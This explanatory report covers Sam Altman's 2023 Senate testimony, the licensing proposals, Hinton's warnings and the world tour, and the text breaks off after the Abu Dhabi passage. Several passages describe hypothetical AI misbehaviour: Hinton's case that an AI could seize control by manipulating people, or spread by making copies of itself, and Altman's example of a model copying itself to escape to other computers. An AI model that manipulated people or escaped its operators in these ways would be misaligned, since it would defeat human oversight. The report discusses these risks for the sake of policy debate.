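# Sam Altman's Senate testimony and world tour, May to June 2023

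## Hinton's warnings and the White House meeting, early May 2023

In May and June 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked governments to regulate his own industry, AI. He met President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House on 4 May, proposed to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that the government license the most powerful AI models, and then made a similar case in capitals around the world. In the same weeks Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose research made such models possible, left Google and began to warn that they might one day take control from people. Observers still disagree about whether Altman was sincere, serving his company's interests, or both.

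### OpenAI and the pause letter

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models can answer questions, write computer code and hold a conversation.

Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could raise money and pay investors a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake (100 times for the earliest investors), with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft became by far the largest investor. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive. Its duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not to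 shareholders. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition mattered commercially because Microsoft's rights covered only technology short of AGI, and the board was to decide when OpenAI had reached it.

Later in March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter whose signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Brown quotes that phrase in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* and reports more than 27,000 signatures. Fortune (2023) reported about 1,100 prominent signatories, including Musk and the Apple cofounder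 Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal, also signed, according to O'Brien (2023) in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. OpenAI had written in February that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of the computing power used for them, and the signatories said that point had come.

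"More powerful than GPT-4" is a vague threshold, and much of the later argument about regulation concerns how to set a better one. A capability threshold applies stricter rules to models that can do certain things, such as help create a new biological agent. A compute threshold applies them to models trained with more than a set amount of calculation. Developers can work out the amount of compute before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model will be able to do. People worry about the capabilities themselves, but somebody has to devise tests for them, and often nobody can run the tests until the model exists. Outsiders could not convert the letter's threshold into a compute threshold because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

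Either kind of threshold can trigger a licensing requirement, under which a developer needs government permission to build or release certain AI models, and the government can withdraw that permission. Unlike a pause, licensing lets developers who hold a licence continue their work. Altman did not sign the letter.

### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton was 75, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and a vice president at Google. In 2012 he and two students had built a neural network, a computer system loosely modelled on the brain's neurons, that learned to distinguish kinds of objects in photographs. *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (Allyn, 2023) describes that work as the foundation of tools from medical scan readers to ChatGPT. Hinton later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. One of the two students,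 Ilya Sutskever, had since become OpenAI's chief scientist.

The New York Times reported Hinton's resignation from Google on 1 May. On Twitter that day, he denied having left in order to criticise the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly" (reprinted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, 2023). Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, wrote that he regretted his life's work, but he told The Spectator, "I don't really have regrets" (*‘We may be history’*, 2023). He gave the magazine three reasons for leaving: he was finding the technical work harder at his age; he wanted to praise Google and thought the praise would be more credible from outside; and anyone on a company's payroll censors himself, whether or not the company asks him to.

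Hinton told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle" (Korn, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*), but he meant on the technology. When PBS asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few months before, he answered, "Not much, really" (*Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI*, 2023). His resignation is therefore poor evidence that anything was hidden at Google. Any complaint he had about a company concerned Google's competitors. He told The Spectator that Google had kept its chatbots back while it led the field, but could no longer do so once OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft.

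### Hinton's argument

For about fifty years Hinton had assumed that computer models would get better by becoming more like brains. He told PBS on 9 May that he had begun to change his mind a year or two earlier, when a Google chatbot called PaLM explained why his jokes were funny. He had long used jokes as a private test of understanding.

A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its units. Hinton put the number of connections at about a trillion in a system like ChatGPT and about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet he reckoned that the chatbot held thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. A thousand times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections is 100,000 times as much per connection. He inferred that the machine had a better learning algorithm, meaning a better procedure for adjusting the connections. The inference is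 loose because it rests on breadth of factual knowledge. A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, so some of the gap must come from the amount of text.

The argument that finally convinced Hinton, a couple of months before he resigned, was that digital models can share what they learn by copying it. Engineers can run one model on 10,000 machines, let each copy learn from different data, and then combine the results by copying the connection strengths across. Hinton estimated that the copies exchange trillions of bits a second, while people talking to each other exchange hundreds. Brains cannot do this because every brain is a bit different, as he put it in a Guardian interview that Technology Times reprinted. But digital models use far more energy. A brain runs on 30 watts, and he estimated that training a large model takes around a megawatt.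 He gave a public lecture on this trade-off on 25 May. Its abstract, in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), contrasts digital computers, which can run the same computation on any number of machines, with low-power analog hardware, where learning depends on the quirks of one particular device. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, since it describes how companies already train their models. The claim that fast sharing will produce something more intelligent than people goes further, and Hinton usually qualified it with a "maybe".

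He accordingly shortened his forecast for machines with greater general intelligence than a person, which he had believed were 30 to 50 years away. That month he told the Guardian five to 20 years, though he would not rule out a year or two, or a hundred years, and he told Allyn "maybe only five". He did not base these numbers on a trend line or a model, nor the 50 per cent chance of AI killing humanity that he gave The Spectator after first declining to name a figure. The 50 per cent expressed ignorance rather than an estimate of the risk, because he was borrowing, in what he admitted was "a very sloppy way", Blaise Pascal's rule of saying 50 per cent when there are two alternatives and very little understanding.

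In *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, Hinton told Bennett and Cuevas that the dangers included fake news so widespread that nobody knows what is true, political polarisation, job losses that benefit only the rich, and defence departments that want machines able to kill. But he thought other people were already covering most of these, and he wanted to talk about AI taking control. Allyn told listeners that Hinton was more concerned about disinformation campaigns than a robot invasion, which reverses Hinton's emphasis. Hinton had said on PBS that fake news was "not the main thing I'm talking about".

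Hinton argued that an AI could take control without being malicious or conscious. People give a system a goal and, to make it efficient, let it set subgoals, as a traveller who wants to reach the airport first looks for a taxi. More control over the world helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to adopt it as a subgoal. It could get that control by persuasion, having read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". Hinton compared people manipulated in this way to a two-year-old who is offered peas or cauliflower and does not realise that he could refuse both. He also gave The Spectator an evolutionary argument that if several AGIs competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would displace the others, and kindness to humans might not help it do so. The weak point in his case is how far a real system would pursue control merely because it is useful, for which he had no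 experimental evidence in 2023.

"I'm not sure there is a solution," Hinton told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 3 May, as O'Brien reported. He thought the pause letter "completely unrealistic", because AI would be too useful in medicine and elsewhere for anyone to stop, and because China would carry on if the West did not. He wanted more money and talent devoted to AI's dangers. He estimated that 99 per cent of spending went on making AI more powerful and 1 per cent on its dangers, and he proposed an even split. He also favoured a strict law, modelled on those against counterfeit money, that would imprison anyone who passed off an AI-generated video as real. He told PBS that the companies were better placed than governments to work out rules for keeping control of a superintelligence, since their researchers could run small experiments as they built it. He said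 he agreed with Altman that development was inevitable. So a week before the Senate hearing, the technology's best-known critic was asking for less state control over the strongest models than Altman was about to request. Both men signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk at the end of the month.

In May 2023, Hinton could think of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. By December 2025, Zhao (2025) reports, he was proposing that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI.

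Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told O'Brien that Hinton was "skipping over" existing harms, including discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography, "to worry about something farther off". She was also upset that he had not used his senior position to speak up in 2020, when Google forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. When Bennett and Cuevas put a general version of the first criticism to him two days later, Hinton said he did not want to distract from those problems, which people should also be working on. He wanted to add another, partly because he thought rival countries could cooperate on a threat they all shared. He conceded to the Guardian that it might be best to keep quiet about extinction for the sake of the other issues, but asked what would follow if "because we didn't talk about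 it, it happens?" This is a fair reply to the charge of distraction, but it does not address Mitchell's criticism of his silence in 2020.

### The meeting of 4 May

The White House was among those asking to speak to Hinton that week, and he told the Guardian that he was putting them all off. On 4 May, Harris hosted a meeting with company heads in the White House's Roosevelt Room, and Biden dropped by, according to Kane (2023), in *Pool Reports of May 4, 2023*. Altman attended with Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a younger AI company backed by Google. Nine officials joined Harris, including the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the president's science adviser.

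In its official readout, the White House named three subjects of discussion: the need for companies to be more transparent with policymakers and the public about their AI systems, the evaluation of whether those systems are safe and do what their makers claim, and their security against malicious attack. Transparency was a particularly sensitive subject for OpenAI, which O'Brien and Boak (2023), in *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google*, described as secretive about its training data. The administration's list of risks covered safety, national security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not include loss of control over AI, Hinton's main subject.

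According to the White House readout, the chief executives agreed that more work was needed on safeguards and committed to "continue engaging with the Administration". The readout lists no promise to let outsiders test a model before release, publish training data, slow down, or accept a licence. It is the White House's own summary and attributes no statements to individual executives, so Altman may have offered more at the meeting. But the administration would have had good reason to announce a firmer pledge, as it did in July when the companies made their voluntary commitments.

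MeriTalk reported that Biden told the executives their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" and that he hoped they could "educate us" about what would best protect society. Harris was sterner. She told the companies they had a "moral obligation" to develop AI safely, and said in a statement afterwards that the administration was open to new regulations and legislation, according to CFO Dive, though she did not specify any.

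The administration had announced three measures that morning, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023):

- The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes.
- Seven developers would open their models to public testing in August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. Benton Institute's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI.
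- The Office of Management and Budget would publish draft guidance on how federal agencies use AI, for public comment.

The DEF CON test came closest to outside scrutiny of the companies. Officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023) that thousands of participants would check the models against the government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and AI Risk Management Framework. Following either document is voluntary, and taking part in the test was too. Heather Frase of Georgetown University told O'Brien and Boak that a single event might be less thorough than a prolonged audit, but would bring skilled people to the problem "in one kind of big burst".

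The White House did not invite Meta to the meeting, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just called AI the company's largest investment. An official told CNN that the administration had wanted the firms "currently leading in the space", especially those with consumer products. Mollman (2023) treats this remark as a snub in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*. The choice was defensible by the official's criterion, since Meta had no rival to ChatGPT on the market. But it meant the government heard from four companies that kept their best models to themselves, and not from the one large American developer that had begun sharing its language models with outside researchers.

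## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 and the proposal to license AI models

Twelve days after the White House meeting, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording in what sounded like his own voice. Software trained on his speeches had produced the voice and ChatGPT had written the words, according to the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if ChatGPT had written an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender instead.

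On the evening before the hearing, Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to 60 members of the House over dinner. By early June he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023).

Two other witnesses took the oath with him. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of language models. Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", though OpenAI and IBM were asking for different kinds of regulation.

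### Altman's written and spoken proposals

In his prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) cautiously suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration would only require a developer to tell the government about a model, while licensing would require it to wait for permission. The text did not propose a new agency. Altman also wanted companies to test their models before release, with outside help, and publish the results. A range of experts and organisations would write the standards and keep them up to date.

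Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. Graham suggested an agency to issue the licences, and Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that". He also agreed that the agency should be able to revoke a licence, even if that put a company out of business.

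John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal in reply:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", enforce safety standards and withdraw licences.
2. The standards would rest on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful. His example was whether a model can copy itself and escape to other computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before release.
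3. Independent audits, by experts who belong to neither the company nor the agency, would check whether the model met the standards.

Five weeks later, in *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) again supported licensing for future models, along with registration and disclosure, but did not mention an agency. At the hearing, he had put an agency first on his list even though Kennedy had not suggested one, so his support for it was not due to politeness towards Graham. But he left it out of both documents that OpenAI had time to prepare.

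### One model through the scheme

Nobody at the hearing set out the whole licensing procedure, but Altman's answers suggest most of the steps for a company that plans to train a model much more powerful than GPT-4.

A company first needs to know whether a licensing law applies to it. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked for a definition, Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest to define, though regulators would have to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought harder to define but more accurate. Altman wanted licences to cover development as well as release, but a company often cannot test for a capability until it has trained the model. A workable law would probably need to use a compute threshold to select models for testing, then regulate them according to their capabilities.

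Ossoff pressed Altman for examples of capabilities that would require a licence. Altman asked to answer in writing, then improvised two examples: helping to create new biological agents, and persuading or manipulating people. The second is a poor dividing line because models in 2023 might already have crossed it. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had cited an unpublished study in which language models with opinions changed their users' views. But Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" and would matter as developers approached AGI, which implies that GPT-4 needed no licence. His improvised examples are not a considered definition, and in his June answers he still listed the definition of models needing a licence among the "open questions".

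Under the proposal, a company whose model could not copy itself but gave useful help with a new pathogen would have to fix that before release. It was much less clear what would count as a pass. Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model must pass, and Altman answered by describing OpenAI's process. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as the share of requests in a risk category that the model should refuse. At other times it judged more loosely whether its understanding of the risks had "converged". He enclosed the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's published account of that model's risks. Several laboratories were still working on standard tests, he said, so an agency set up that summer would have had to begin by writing the tests.

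Auditors would then check the results. Altman testified that before releasing any new system OpenAI already "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". In his prepared text he claimed less, writing that external experts gave "feedback" and that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had made a "preliminary" evaluation of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. This outside testing was useful, but it fell short of the audit he described to Kennedy because there was no public standard to check the model against and no regulator to act on the result.

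If the model passes, the agency grants the licence and the company releases the model. If the company later breaks the rules, the agency withdraws the licence. Withdrawal works when the model runs on the company's servers, as GPT-4 did, because the company can switch it off, but it does little once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. A model can also gain new capabilities after it has passed. Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, open-source software from outside developers that gave OpenAI's technology access to the internet and the ability to write code. He said, "We need both predeployment and postdeployment."

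### The rival plans

Marcus wanted the strictness of the rules to depend on how many people would use a system. Before a company released a system to 100 million people, the system would go through a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. The company would have to make a "safety case", arguing that the benefits outweighed the harms, and outside scientists would examine it. A "nimble monitoring agency" would watch the product after release and have the power to recall it. Marcus also wanted public money for research on more trustworthy AI. His written follow-up, *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), proposed simple registration for small research releases and greater scrutiny as the scale grew.

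Marcus's plan would have applied immediately to a product as popular as ChatGPT, which Altman's would not have covered. But a model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous even with a hundred users, and Marcus's lighter rules for small releases might allow it. A law could use both thresholds, since they cover different dangers.

Marcus also suggested a global, neutral body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to do research on AI safety. He had separately proposed an international AI agency to regulate the technology. Altman supported the idea of global oversight and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, as a precedent.

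IBM wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach it called precision regulation. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) argued that a wrench can help assemble a desk or an aeroplane, but the rules for desks and aeroplanes do not depend on the wrench. Her plan had four parts: stricter rules for riskier uses, a clear definition of high-risk uses, disclosure so that people know when they are dealing with AI, and impact assessments that include tests for bias. A system that helps decide who gets a loan would face many more demands than a chatbot that recommends restaurants.

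Hirono saw a difficulty with regulating AI by use: the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and its developer cannot know in advance which use a customer intends. The plan is better suited to harms such as biased hiring, where an identifiable company chooses to use the system for a known purpose. It also suited IBM, which sells AI tools to other businesses, because rules about use apply first to whoever deploys the tool.

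When Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." On licences, she said "some of them, potentially, yes". Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, later asked whether she could imagine needing a nimble agency of the kind Marcus had described. She said, "Oh, absolutely," but her position had changed little. Asked to encourage Congress to design one, she talked about giving it the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI, and ended with "So, yes." In her written answers of 5 June, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), she recommended enforcement by "relevant regulatory agencies with technical expertise" and did not ask for a new agency.

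Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, distrusted agencies. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, including through class actions. Altman thought people could already sue but said clearer laws would be good. He did not claim the protection of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In June Altman added that AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users should share responsibility according to what each controls.

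Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, such as on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit works long before a judgment, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. Blumenthal remarked that the duty of care Montgomery favoured would fit with a private right to sue, and she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." Three weeks later, Montgomery included enforcement by agencies "rather than through a private right of action" among IBM's recommendations.

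Hawley's plan has an advantage, since a company cannot capture every possible plaintiff. It is weakest against the dangers Altman wanted licences to prevent. No company could pay the damages for an engineered pandemic, and a court would hear the case only after the harm was done.

### The objections to licensing

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it is meant to control. Hawley said this usually happened to American agencies. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted a new agency, asked Marcus about the risks of creating one. Marcus described how capture could happen with AI: the government appears to act, little changes, and the rules are so burdensome that only big companies can meet them.

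Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend other people. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told CNBC (2023) that offering Altman the job was "not an accountability posture".

Altman told Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few other leaders. He said small companies, open-source developers and independent researchers should have room to work under lighter rules, though he acknowledged that a smaller model could still cause great harm. Lighter rules would suit a small firm that stays small, but a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually reach the licensing threshold and then need permission under standards that OpenAI had helped to shape. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European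 Parliament, similarly told The New York Times that licensing and testing could benefit established companies like Altman's.

Booker asked Altman directly about concentration in the industry. Altman replied that few companies could afford to train the leading models anyway, and that having fewer to watch had benefits as well as dangers. If he was right about the cost, a licence would add only a little to the existing barrier to entry. But a regulator that finds it convenient to watch only a few companies has a reason not to want more of them.

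Not all of the technology industry supported licensing. IBM opposed a new agency, and CCIA (2023), a technology trade association, responded to the hearing by urging Congress to apply existing laws before "creating additional layers of bureaucracy".

Blumenthal's doubts came from his 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general. He warned the witnesses that without money and scientific expertise in a new agency, "you guys will run circles around them". Margaret Mitchell, the critic of Hinton, now at the AI company Hugging Face, told CNBC that creating an agency would "completely slow down any progress on regulation", since the government already underfunded the ones it had. Delay matters less for a licence meant for future models, because existing agencies could enforce existing laws in the meantime. Blumenthal's objection is harder to answer, because even with help from outside auditors, the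 agency would need staff who could tell a good audit from a bad one, and OpenAI's own standard for a safe model was partly a matter of judgment.

Altman himself raised the problem of China. The first danger he named to Welch was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Graham thought no scheme would work unless it dealt with China. Altman replied only that some set of controls had to have global effect. Earlier, he had argued more fully to Durbin that the United States could set international standards because advanced models need scarce chips and because the country has power over the companies involved. He admitted that global standards sounded "naive". Chip controls could make it harder for a Chinese company to train a large model, but they could not by themselves make the company run American safety tests.

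### The worst fear and the pause

Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs in reply, and Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was.

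Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. He did not mention extinction, although he signed a statement about it two weeks later. Near the end of the hearing, he told the senators that they had spent most of the day on current risks and should also plan for more capable models.

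Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about these fears was "very apparent physically". His remark carries some weight because he was a critic of OpenAI and had just described it as "largely beholden to Microsoft". But he was judging Altman's manner, and Altman could sincerely fear the technology and still prefer rules that suited his company.

Hawley asked all three witnesses about the proposed six-month pause. Marcus had signed the letter calling for it but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". He would have held back only large-scale releases, until their makers had good safety cases. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly, because nobody had said what would happen when the six months ended. He preferred audits and safety standards to a "calendar-clock pause", though he expected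 that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and have to stop. Until an agency existed, OpenAI itself would decide when to stop.

### What Altman swore about OpenAI

Booker counted OpenAI's unusual structure in Altman's favour and called him "a bit of a unicorn". Altman was under oath, so his exact words about the company matter.

Altman said in his opening statement, "We are governed by a nonprofit." In his prepared text, he wrote that the nonprofit "fully controlled" the for-profit subsidiary, that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees, and that Microsoft "has no board seat and does not control OpenAI". Marcus was unpersuaded. He told the senators, "Missions drift," and warned that other people could buy such companies and do what they liked with them.

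Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," Altman replied. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said, "I'm doing this because I love it." Having no equity removed his most obvious financial motive for seeking favourable rules. Kennedy did not ask whether he might gain from the company's success in other ways.

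On advertising, Altman told Hawley that "we don't have an ad-based business model" and that OpenAI was not trying to build profiles of its users or get them to use ChatGPT more. He said he would love them to use it less because the company was short of chips. He told Ossoff that OpenAI tried to design systems that "do not maximize for engagement". Only Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads. "I wouldn't say never," Altman answered, though he said he really liked the subscription model. In his written reply to Durbin in June, Altman wrote, "We do not sell ads," without mentioning that this might change.

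In his answer on the pause, Altman told Hawley, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," and said that OpenAI had no plans to do so in the next six months. The letter had asked for a pause of the same length, but Altman was describing a schedule and did not promise to keep to it. He also spoke only of GPT-5, while the letter covered any system more powerful than GPT-4.

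## Altman's tour of world capitals, May and June 2023

Altman testified before the Senate in the first week of a world tour. The day before, in Toronto, he said it was "exhausting to always talk about the downsides and not the upsides" (Brownell, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talks about AI’s promise and peril*). After Washington he went to Rio de Janeiro and Lagos, then to Europe in late May, and in June to the Middle East, India, South Korea and Japan.

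### The route and the meetings

Counts of the stops differ because they cover different things. 80 Level's *OpenAI CEO To Go on Global Tour to Engage with Users* lists 16 planned cities, and ETCentric's *OpenAI’s Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023) adds Melbourne to make 17. Altman added Warsaw and Lisbon during the tour. OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023), written afterwards, gives 25 cities in 22 countries over four weeks, but it counts the travels of a team that Altman led. Business Insider's *Sam Altman is AI's compelling preacher* (2023) counts 16 countries in three months, a period long enough to include his earlier trip to Japan, where he met the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on 10 April.

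Many of the leaders Altman met wanted a share of the industry as well as rules for it. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, who met him in Madrid on 22 May, put rules first. He called for a global supervisory body and promised to prioritize the EU's draft AI Act when Spain took over the presidency of the EU's Council, according to La Moncloa's *The President of the Government of Spain advocates guaranteeing Artificial Intelligence* (2023). French President Emmanuel Macron met Altman the next day. No European company was among the leaders in generative AI, and Macron's office told Rose and Hummel that it wanted regulation to protect users and democracy without giving up innovation.

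In Warsaw, Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki asked how Polish companies could take part in developing AI. Altman, who was looking for office space, said he wanted a "research and engineering office in Europe, not a regulatory one", according to Polskie Radio's *OpenAI eyes Poland for new office location, praises local IT talent* (2023).

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Their joint statement, in *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats", which were missing from the White House's list three weeks earlier. The three executives also agreed to work with a new British taskforce on AI models, which had an initial £100 million. Altman met the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, in Munich the next day. By 2 June he had also met Ursula von der Leyen, president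 of the European Commission, who wrote that "we must mitigate risks and build trust" (Goyal, *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'*, 2023).

Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, came closest to Altman's own position. On 5 June he told Altman that AI was "like developing nuclear weapons" and needed an international convention and organisation, according to the Embassy of Israel's *President Herzog meets OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Narendra Modi of India was more interested in growth. His reply to Altman on Twitter, published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2023), welcomed collaborations "that can accelerate our digital transformation" and did not mention risk. Altman suggested that countries like India fund AI research that would improve public services such as health care, according to Phartiyal's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (2023).

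Altman met South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, in Seoul on 9 June. Yoon wanted global standards to prevent harmful side effects from AI. Altman was interested in Korean memory chips. He also asked Yoon to reduce regulations on AI products while helping to set international standards, according to The Korea Times' *President Yoon, OpenAI CEO discuss ways to enhance AI cooperation* (2023). Less than four weeks earlier, he had asked the Senate for an agency that could put a company out of business. The two requests are compatible only if the strict rules and the light ones apply to different models, and OpenAI had published such a proposal during the tour.

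### The proposal for an international agency

On 22 May, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a proposal Altman wrote with two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It is about "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

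They expected that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for such systems. The agency would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model, and set security requirements. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the projects. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. The agency would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Each country would decide other questions, such as what an AI may say.

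The three founders also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project for them to join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. Altman had proposed nothing so restrictive to the Senate, where he had rejected a six-month pause. A yearly limit could slow the leading developers for much longer than six months, but the founders did not suggest a rate or a way to measure capability growth.

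Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would face no licences or audits of this kind. The founders wrote that today's systems carried risks "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and that society's likely approaches to them seemed appropriate. This makes Altman's request to Yoon consistent with his testimony. The strict part of his programme applied only to products that did not yet exist, so everything OpenAI was selling fell under the lenient part.

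The comparison with the IAEA fails when it comes to detecting theft. Plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, and anyone who steals some leaves less behind, so nuclear inspectors can check the stock against the records. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Tracking compute solves part of the problem, since training a leading model takes a large data centre full of scarce chips, which is hard to hide. But running a finished model takes far less hardware. An AI inspectorate could plausibly monitor who trains the strongest models, but it would have much more trouble tracking a stolen one, so its power to set security levels may matter more than its power to inspect.

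### The statement on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, who had left extinction out of his testimony, signed it, as did Hinton and hundreds of others. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) reported it that morning. Unlike the March letter, the statement didn't call for any specific action, so people who disagreed about a pause or a licence could all sign it.

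Critics objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harms AI was already causing, as Mitchell had said of Hinton's warnings. *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators* (Newman, Miller and Hughes, 2023) reports that some politicians and policymakers likewise considered the tour a smokescreen that would distract from price-fixing, antitrust violations and invasions of privacy. European lawmakers, at least, were not distracted. Two weeks after the statement, the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act, which dealt largely with systems already in use. The criticism applies more strongly to Altman's own programme, which left present systems to ordinary measures.

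Other critics thought he was taking the danger too lightly. Protesters outside his talk at University College London on 24 May carried a sign reading "Stop the suicide AGI race", and Altman came out to speak to them. One protester, the Oxford student Gideon Futerman, told Perrigo (2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*) that Altman had said safety work could not be separated from capabilities work, that nobody could stop AI development, and that OpenAI was not in a race. The last claim is hard to believe, since OpenAI had cited the "competitive landscape" as one reason for keeping GPT-4's training data secret.

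### Abu Dhabi, Beijing and Tokyo

Altman told an audience in Abu Dhabi on 6 June that "we face existential risk", and he again offered the IAEA as a model for an international agency on AI. According to Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023), he called his message "nuanced" because AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". He also said that "these are tools and not creatures that we're building". Warner (2023), in *Sam Altman*, took this remark as tempering the statement Altman had signed a week before. The idea of an agency was welcome there. The Emirati minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, had called in May for a global coalition to regulate the technology and compared it with nuclear oversight.

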